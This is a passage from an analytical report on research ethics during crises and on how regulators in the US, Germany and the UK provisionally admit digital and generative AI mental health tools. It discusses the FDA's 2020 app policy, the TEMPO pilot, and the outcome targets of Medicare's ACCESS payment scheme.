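The ethical dispute goes back to at least April 2020, when the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman published *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* in *Science*. The blog post *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020) reproduces much of the paper. Writing about drugs and vaccines, London and Kimmelman attack three assumptions that people use to excuse poor studies in a crisis.

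1. Some evidence now is better than good evidence later. London and Kimmelman reply that small, weak studies often show promise that later trials fail to confirm. Such false leads draw resources away from treatments that work, and they make patients and doctors less willing to join a proper trial.
2. Randomising patients conflicts with the duty to care for them. It does not, they argue, as long as experts are uncertain which treatment is better, because then no participant gets care known to be inferior.
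3. Researchers may study what they like, as they like. London and Kimmelman answer that health systems depend on the results to make decisions, so researchers owe the public useful ones.

They ask that every trial address an important question, have a rigorous design, follow a plan registered in advance, report its results completely and promptly, and have a realistic chance of finishing in time to be useful. One of their examples, which *Back to WHAT?* quotes, is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. More than 18 trials in North America planned to enrol over 75,000 patients to test nearly the same idea. They also advise regulators against emergency authorisation for unproven treatments.

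Trials of AI tools have some of the same faults. Most of the 20 trials of generative tools in the meta-analysis that Yesil summarises had a high risk of bias, and the Swedish trial stopped well short of its planned size. In *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020), London and Kimmelman recommend shared "master protocols" that test several treatments side by side. Researchers would learn more from a shared trial of several chatbots, a workbook and a waiting list than from another small trial of one company's product.

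One reply is that delay also causes deaths. An opinion article in UnHerd claims that the system of ethical approval in medicine probably caused tens of thousands of deaths during the pandemic. This is the writer's own estimate, and the article criticizes the committees that decide whether research may go ahead. Its argument therefore supports approving trials quickly more than it supports skipping trials. Pandemic guidelines mostly aimed for faster approval. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* (2026) finds that they were meant to maintain ethical standards while making procedures more flexible, for example by letting ethics committees meet online.

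The pandemic also showed that large trials can be fast. Dellsén reports in *Hurried Science and the Tracking Problem* that many early studies of hydroxychloroquine planned to enrol 100 people or fewer, and some had no control group. A British trial that compared 4,716 patients then found that the drug did not reduce deaths, which settled the question for most scientists. Trials of AI tools cannot match that speed, because relapses of depression over a year take longer to count than deaths within 28 days.

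Dellsén accepts that crises need hurried research and asks whether other scientists can see which shortcuts the researchers took. Readers can discount a trial if they are told it had only ten participants, but they will trust a result too much if researchers moved patients between groups without saying so. A four-week trial comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is a visible compromise when researchers report the design plainly. Changing the chatbot's model after the trial without announcing it is more like a hidden compromise, because clinicians may keep relying on results from a version their patients no longer use.

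In *Proportionate action requires a decision rule*, Mendes Neto and Mendes (2026) propose a middle position for preventing suicide among young people. They would accept weaker evidence when doing nothing has serious consequences and the measure is easy to bear, reversible and possible to monitor, but would demand stronger evidence for measures that are coercive, irreversible or burdensome for the system. They also reject requiring good data before acting, because places with the greatest need often have the weakest records.

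Their rule suits AI tools better than a single standard would. Offering a free tool to people who keep their places on a waiting list is reversible and easy to monitor, so a health service could start with modest evidence of benefit and good evidence of safety. Closing a clinic's therapy posts because a chatbot is available is hard to undo, so it should require long-term, direct comparisons with therapy. The rule is harder to apply to general chatbots, because people can stop using them at any time but no health service monitors how those people fare.

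A waiting list also makes it easier to run a good trial fairly. A service with 1,000 people waiting and enough money to pay for 500 places on an AI tool could assign the places by lottery, give everyone else a workbook, and follow both groups for a year without moving anybody down the list. Even if a fifth dropped out, the remaining 400 in each group would give the trial about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The service would also learn how many people in each group gave up their place in the queue, a figure now missing from arguments about whether AI tools replace human care.

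## What happened to emergency permissions, and how AI tools are now admitted

In April 2020 the FDA let companies sell apps for psychiatric disorders without submitting clinical evidence, and in November 2023 it withdrew that permission. Congress and federal agencies, however, have kept extending the emergency exceptions for remote care. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom now have provisional routes for digital treatments, and one generative AI therapy tool has entered the American route. These routes require far more evidence than the 2020 policy did, but the American route sets no common deadline for producing it.

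### The FDA's policy of April 2020

An American company that wants to sell an app as a medical treatment normally has to satisfy the FDA first. *Second Thoughts on FDA's Covid-Era Mental Health App Policy* (Mattioli, 2021) describes the evidence behind two products. Pear Therapeutics submitted a 12-week trial with 399 patients for reSET, an app for substance misuse. Akili had five studies of EndeavorRx, a video game that treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with more than 600 children.

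On 14 April 2020 the FDA announced a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning that it would not enforce parts of the law but the law would not change. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Therapeutic Devices for Psychiatric Disorders* (2020) sets out the terms. Companies no longer had to notify the FDA before selling an app or show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. They didn't have to register, list their products, give them a unique identifier or report corrections and removals. The FDA also waived the clinical data it usually requires for computerised behavioural therapy.

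In return, the agency described how companies should test their software, protect it against attack and label it. It recommended including an instruction on the label to contact a physician before using the app, according to Goodwin's *FDA’s COVID-19 Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Devices for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* (2020). The policy covered products for depression, generalised anxiety, PTSD, insomnia and several other conditions, but excluded those for conditions that may need urgent treatment, such as suicidality.

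The behavioural therapy apps that the FDA had cleared earlier were prescription products for use alongside a clinician's treatment. Its emergency policy also covered products that people could buy without a prescription. The FDA did not say whether AI tools qualified, but lawyers who read the policy at the time thought they probably did.

The FDA's reasons were much the same as those for remote care. Patients had lost access to in-person treatment, apps would reduce contact with clinics, and the agency considered the risk low. Mattioli compares the policy with earlier emergency decisions, such as those on an anthrax vaccine in 2005 and on swine flu tests and medicines in 2009. Those decisions authorised particular products, whereas in 2020 the FDA opened the market to a whole class of products it had not examined. It did not limit their number or ask for data on how patients fared. Because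 it had also waived registration and listing, it had no complete record of what companies were selling under the policy.

### What companies did with the permission

Without such a record, Mattioli compared companies' websites before and after the announcement. Woebot had offered to help people feel their best, but by summer 2020 it was advertising "clinically-validated therapy programs" for problems including postpartum depression and substance abuse. Another chatbot, Youper, changed its description from "Emotional Health Assistant" to "AI Therapy". Orexo, a Swedish drug company that had been seeking FDA clearance for three apps, launched all three.

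Mattioli admits there is no direct evidence that the policy caused the new wording. Demand for mental health support was rising, so companies might have made bolder claims anyway. The third example, Moodfit, is weak evidence because its new slogan, "Fitness for Your Mental Health", is hardly a medical claim. Orexo's case is stronger because the company already wanted clearance and launched without it.

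Mattioli worried that people might tell a "therapist" app things that its maker could pass on to other companies, because many of the apps fell outside the American privacy law that binds health care providers. Mattioli also worried that if many apps turned out not to work, disappointed users might give up on all of them, including good ones, and investors would stop funding them.

Akili is the strongest case for the policy. It released EndeavorRx in April 2020, two months before the FDA authorised the game, and in 2023 it used the same policy to sell a version for adults, which the FDA authorised in 2024. Other companies did worse. Pear went bankrupt in April 2023, and Woebot closed its app without ever obtaining FDA authorisation for its therapy programs. Mattioli had feared that bad products would make patients lose faith and investment collapse. Investment did collapse, but perhaps for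 a different reason. Pear's chief executive blamed insurers that refused to pay even for products the FDA had authorised.

### An ending with a way out

According to Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020), the FDA intended the policy to last only as long as the public health emergency. The federal emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and the agency then gave companies 180 days to adjust. After 90 days, they had to register, list their products and report corrections. Companies with a marketing application under FDA review by 7 November 2023 could keep selling while the agency decided. Those without one had to stop distributing the product as a treatment.

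This is a good model for ending a provisional permission. Companies knew when the permission would end, had time to prepare evidence, and did not have to cut off their users while the FDA reviewed an application.

But a company could also keep its app on the market by changing its claims. Goodwin notes that the policy's second part, on low-risk wellness products, only restated rules from before the pandemic, so it did not expire with the emergency. The FDA does not regulate software that promotes relaxation or reduces stress without reference to a disease. It also leaves alone some low-risk software for people with a diagnosis, such as an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to help them maintain their coping skills. A company that had marketed its app as therapy in 2020 could therefore market it as a wellness product again and keep selling it. Nobody can say how many companies did this,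 because the number that used the policy is unknown.

### Remote care: extension after extension

Before 2020, Medicare paid for remote visits mainly when the patient lived in a rural area and made the call from a clinic or another approved site. The government suspended those limits in March 2020. That December, Congress made part of the change permanent, letting Medicare keep paying for remote mental health visits from patients' homes anywhere in the country. Patients had to have seen the clinician in person within the six months before the first remote visit, and to have further in-person visits later.

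Congress has since repeatedly postponed both that condition and the end of the wider waivers. The waivers lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down, and Congress restored them retroactively in November. They now run to 31 December 2027, almost eight years after the emergency rules began.

The postponed requirement for an in-person first visit deserved more attention than it got. Clinicians in 2020 doubted that they could diagnose new patients remotely or form a bond with them. An in-person first visit would address both concerns, but it would also exclude people who live far from any clinic. A trial or a staged introduction could have shown which effect was larger, but because of the repeated delays, no one has been able to learn this from Medicare's own patients.

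The rules on controlled drugs changed in a similar way. A 2008 law generally requires clinicians to examine patients in person before prescribing controlled drugs, such as stimulants, online. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates these drugs, suspended the requirement in March 2020. In 2023 it proposed restoring much of the requirement, but after receiving about 38,000 comments it extended the suspension instead. The fourth extension runs until 31 December 2026.

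Australia temporarily added phone and video appointments to its public insurance in March 2020 and made them permanent from January 2022, while the United States repeatedly postponed a decision. As a safeguard, Australia kept a requirement that for most remote appointments with a family doctor, patients must have seen that doctor or practice in person within the previous 12 months. Some groups, such as homeless people, are exempt.

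Australia made remote care permanent after less than two years of use, before researchers had published the large record studies from London, so its decision is not evidence that remote care works as well as in-person care over many years. But permanence let patients and clinics plan, and the government had chosen a rule about in-person contact on its merits. American clinics have had to prepare several times for the possible end of their main source of payment.

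### Done and Cerebral

Done, an American company that sold subscriptions for ADHD treatment over the internet, shows how a business could exploit the relaxed prescribing rules. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, over the prescription of more than 40 million stimulant pills. Prosecutors said the company earned over $100 million from these prescriptions. They also said it kept first consultations short, pressed clinicians to prescribe even when patients did not qualify, and discouraged follow-up appointments. In November 2025 a jury in San Francisco convicted both executives of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs.

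Cerebral, which offered a wider range of mental health care, agreed in November 2024 to pay more than $3.6 million to resolve a federal investigation into practices that had encouraged improper stimulant prescriptions. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company. In a separate case that year, the Federal Trade Commission accused it of passing sensitive data about nearly 3.2 million people to other companies, including social media platforms.

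These cases show that licensed clinicians do not always make a service safe. Both companies employed them, but managers set targets and appointment lengths that made good care difficult. An AI tool with a clinician in charge could have the same weakness if the company decides how many patients that clinician must oversee. The cases do not show that remote prescribing is usually careless, since most clinicians who used the exception worked for neither company. Nor do they show that an in-person rule would have stopped the abuse, because doctors have run "pill mills" from ordinary offices.

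Investigators also had records to work from, because a stimulant prescription has a named prescriber and American pharmacies record it in state databases. A chatbot's conversations are recorded only on the company's servers, so outsiders would probably take longer to notice a similar abuse.

### Why temporary rules last

The people hurt by ending an exception are easy to identify. Many Medicare patients kept using remote mental health care after the emergency, and if the old rules returned, large numbers of them would have to travel, change clinician or stop treatment. Clinicians have given up consulting rooms, and companies have built their business on remote visits. All of them have reason to lobby for an extension. A patient whose relapse would have been noticed in person has no reason to lobby against it, because nobody knows that an in-person visit would have caught the relapse.

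The FDA's policy on apps had few such defenders. No single product had many patients who depended on it, insurers seldom paid, and companies that wanted to stay on the market could apply for authorisation or tone down their claims. The end of the policy is therefore weak evidence that a regulator could withdraw a popular AI tool as easily. OpenAI, for instance, restored GPT-4o for a time because users objected to losing it.

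A rule that has lasted may still be a good one, since useful policies also acquire defenders. Legislators ought to count what patients would lose if remote care ended. The stronger criticism of the American extensions concerns how Congress made them. Most were part of spending laws passed close to a deadline, and their new expiry dates followed the budget calendar rather than the reporting date of any particular study.

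Mendes Neto and Mendes would accept weaker evidence for measures that are easy to undo. A provisional permission for an AI tool is easy to undo on its first day, but less so once a hundred thousand people use the tool and the clinic has let its therapists go. A regulator can keep the permission easier to undo by limiting the number of users, requiring services to keep offering appointments, or stating in advance what result would end it.

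### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The current American route for unauthorised digital treatments is TEMPO, which FDA announced in December 2025. It too depends on enforcement discretion, but on much narrower terms, which FDA sets out in *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025). The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. Their products must be for use with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not pose a potential serious risk to patients.

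A company can use the exception only for patients in ACCESS, a payment scheme run by CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare. To offer the same product as a treatment to anyone else, it needs ordinary authorisation. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* adds that the agency generally expects participants to register and list their devices, so FDA will know who the participants are, which it did not in 2020.

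If the FDA follows up with an applicant, it may require evidence that the product is adequately safe and works as designed, and grounds for reasonably expecting a benefit. It also looks for a plan to collect and analyse data from real use, goals for patients' outcomes, and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks. Participants must share their data and are expected to apply for authorisation eventually. Taking part does not guarantee success, and the FDA may ask for further evidence.

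Patients must consent, and Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025) explains that clinicians must tell them the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive specified data about them. Orrick's *CMS and FDA Announce Initiatives to Expand Access to Digital Health Technologies* (2025) also describes consent as mandatory. A company may ask the FDA not to enforce its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review in research. If the FDA agrees, the consent that ACCESS requires has to provide much of the protection those rules would otherwise give patients.

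The main gap in the published terms is that they set no deadline for a company's marketing application. Each company proposes its own timetable and discusses it with the FDA. The terms also do not name a result that would automatically end a company's participation. A firm with disappointing data could ask for more time, and by then it might have many patients. Separately, CMS may disenrol participants that fail its standards for quality, safety or outcomes, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

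### A generative therapist on the telephone

FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, and two of them treat depression and anxiety. SonderMind's app is for adults aged 22 and over to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app is not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or PTSD.

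The other is Limbic, whose Limbic Care app did no better than a workbook at reducing symptoms in the trial by McFadyen and colleagues. Its new product, Unpacked, is the first generative mental health tool in the pilot. A voice agent phones patients at agreed times and conducts 20-minute CBT sessions. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, gets real-time safety alerts and can take over.

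This is similar in form to the emergency care of 2020, when much of the contact was by phone. It also works on a landline, so it could reach older people who have no smartphone or broadband. However, it has no view of the patient, and the patient is no longer talking to the clinician.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the devices it selects for the uses in the pilot, so admission to TEMPO does not show that a product works. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by the consultancy Innolitics, counts seven published papers, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation of Limbic's therapy agents in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. It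 also notes that the public cannot tell exactly what the FDA reviewed. Harper mentions a study in which patients formed a stronger alliance with a voice agent than with the same programme in text. That supports the choice of voice, but it is little evidence of whether either version relieves depression.

TEMPO is open only to manufacturers based in the United States. Limbic, which MedTech Dive describes as a London company, can still qualify because the FDA counts a company as US-based if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records at a registered US facility. Limbic set up its own medical group so that it could enrol as a Medicare provider. The same business therefore makes the tool, employs the clinicians who oversee it and collects the data on how well it works. State law still applies, so strict rules on AI therapy like those in Illinois could keep the service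 out of some states.

Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices on 29 September and found no generative tool for mental health with full authorisation. In July 2026 the FDA did clear Motivista, a prescription product for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it does not use AI to converse. The agency issued no guidance after its advisory committee met in November 2025, but it did let Limbic into TEMPO, which was probably more important for patients than a guidance document. That was a public action, though Moen, who writes for an app maker, says the agency took none after the meeting.

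### What Medicare pays for

ACCESS began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. Medicare usually pays for appointments, whereas ACCESS pays organisations for managing a condition and withholds part of the money until there are results. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment for depression or anxiety at $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% and the patient pays 20%.

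Limbic has waived the patients' share, which leaves at most $144 for the first year. CMS pays this at $12 a month until it has paid half, after six months. It settles the other $72 after the year is over. To earn the full amount, a company needs at least half its patients to reach their targets:

- A patient who starts with 10 points or more on the PHQ-9 depression scale must improve by at least 5 points. One who starts below 10 must finish below 10.
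- A patient who starts with 10 or more on the GAD-7 anxiety scale must improve by at least 4 points. One who starts below 10 must finish below 10.
- The patient must also answer a question about overall change since the start, though any answer will do.

Patients have to meet both symptom targets, and those who drop out count as failures. This standard is stricter than the one used in many of the trials, and it keeps the company from improving its results by losing patients who are doing badly. If 20 of 100 patients drop out, the company needs 50 of the other 80 (62.5%) to meet both targets.

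The timing is less strict. A company may submit final scores for depression and anxiety up to 180 days before the end of the year, and a patient who is better at month seven but ill again at month eleven still counts as a success. CMS should still be able to see such relapses because it keeps collecting scores every quarter.

Meeting the targets also does not show that the tool caused the improvement. Patients enter the first year with a score of at least 10 on one of the two scales, and people who enrol when they feel worst tend to improve somewhat without treatment. If 40 in 100 patients would have reached the targets anyway, a company could earn its full payment with a tool that helped only ten more. To judge the tool, researchers need to know how similar patients fared without it. CMS's *Beneficiary Notices* contains standard wording for a control group, so the agency evidently plans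 some comparison, which will be better evidence than the companies' own before-and-after scores.

Another rule could discourage companies from referring patients to human clinicians. CMS reduces a company's payments when too many of its patients start certain substitute services elsewhere. The rule reasonably aims to keep Medicare from paying twice for the same care, but for depression and anxiety these services include a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, which is usually the first step with a new psychiatrist or therapist. A company therefore has some financial reason to keep a patient who would be better off with a person. The effect is smaller for patients who already have a therapist, because ongoing therapy sessions do not count as substitute services.

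The scheme's low rates favour automation. Anh Kremer, an executive at a Minnesota mental health provider, welcomed the scheme until she saw the rates. "The economics just don't work," she says in Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*. Harper sees the rates as an invitation to use new technology. Both are probably right, because $180 would pay for only one or two ordinary therapy sessions.

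The small payment per patient also limits how much oversight a clinician can give. If a clinician costs the company $100,000 a year, it needs about 700 patients at $144 each to cover that salary, even if it earns every payment in full and has no other costs. If each patient had one 20-minute session a week, there would be more than 230 hours of conversation weekly. One clinician could not listen to all of it and would have to rely on summaries and alerts, some of which would presumably also come from software. Limbic's announcements do not give its actual ratio of patients to clinicians, and it may subsidise the service for a while. Still, such a small outcome-based payment makes it harder to fund the clinician oversight that makes the tool comparable with remote care.

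### Provisional routes in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's parliament passed its law on prescription apps in 2019, before the emergency, and the first apps became available in October 2020. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe any app in an official directory, and the public insurers have to pay for it. The medicines and devices regulator, BfArM, admits an app permanently if the maker has already shown a benefit. If not, the maker can apply for a provisional listing. For this, the app must meet requirements on safety, quality and data protection, and the maker must give a plausible reason to expect a benefit and submit a study plan.

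A provisional listing lasts 12 months, and BfArM can extend it by up to another 12. By then, the maker must produce a comparative study showing that patients do better with the app than without it. If the maker does not, BfArM removes the app from the directory and insurers stop paying for it. BfArM has removed several apps.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, can use a process called early value assessment to recommend a promising product while the company and the health service collect more evidence. NICE lists the gaps in the evidence and sets a period for filling them, generally a few years, after which it decides whether to recommend routine use. It can change or withdraw the recommendation earlier if the company does not do what it agreed to. In 2023 NICE recommended several digital therapies on these terms for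 adults with depression or anxiety, for use in the public therapy service with support from a clinician.

A NICE recommendation does not license a product, which must already meet the rules for medical devices. Local services decide whether to buy it. According to Fierce Healthcare, Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in Britain as a Class IIa (low to medium risk) device.

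| Permission | Time limit | Evidence owed | If the evidence is poor or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA policy of 2020 | The public health emergency, then 180 days | None on patients' outcomes while it lasted | Sales as a treatment had to stop unless the FDA was reviewing an application |
| TEMPO | No common limit; each company agrees a timetable with the FDA | Data from real use, interim reports, then a marketing application | No authorisation outside the pilot; CMS can also remove a company from ACCESS |
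| German provisional listing | 12 months, or 24 with an extension | A comparative study showing benefit | Removal from the directory, and public insurers stop paying |
| British early value assessment | Set for each group of products | Data on the gaps that NICE has listed | NICE can change or withdraw its recommendation |

Germany has the clearest deadline of the four, and a company that misses it loses insurers' payment and, with it, most of its customers at once. Insurers pay for this leniency in the meantime, because makers can largely set their own prices in the first year. The standard of proof is also modest. An app can secure a permanent place by doing better than no app, without being compared with a therapist, and a study that ends within the trial year cannot show the effects of several years of use.

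A deadline of one or two years is also awkward for generative tools, because the model may change several times before the study has results. German rules require makers to tell BfArM about significant changes to a listed app, so the agency can at least ask whether the old results still apply. TEMPO's published terms do not require a company to keep one version of its model throughout the pilot, though the FDA could ask for that when it agrees the details with each participant. Without such a condition, Limbic might apply for authorisation with data from several different versions of its model.
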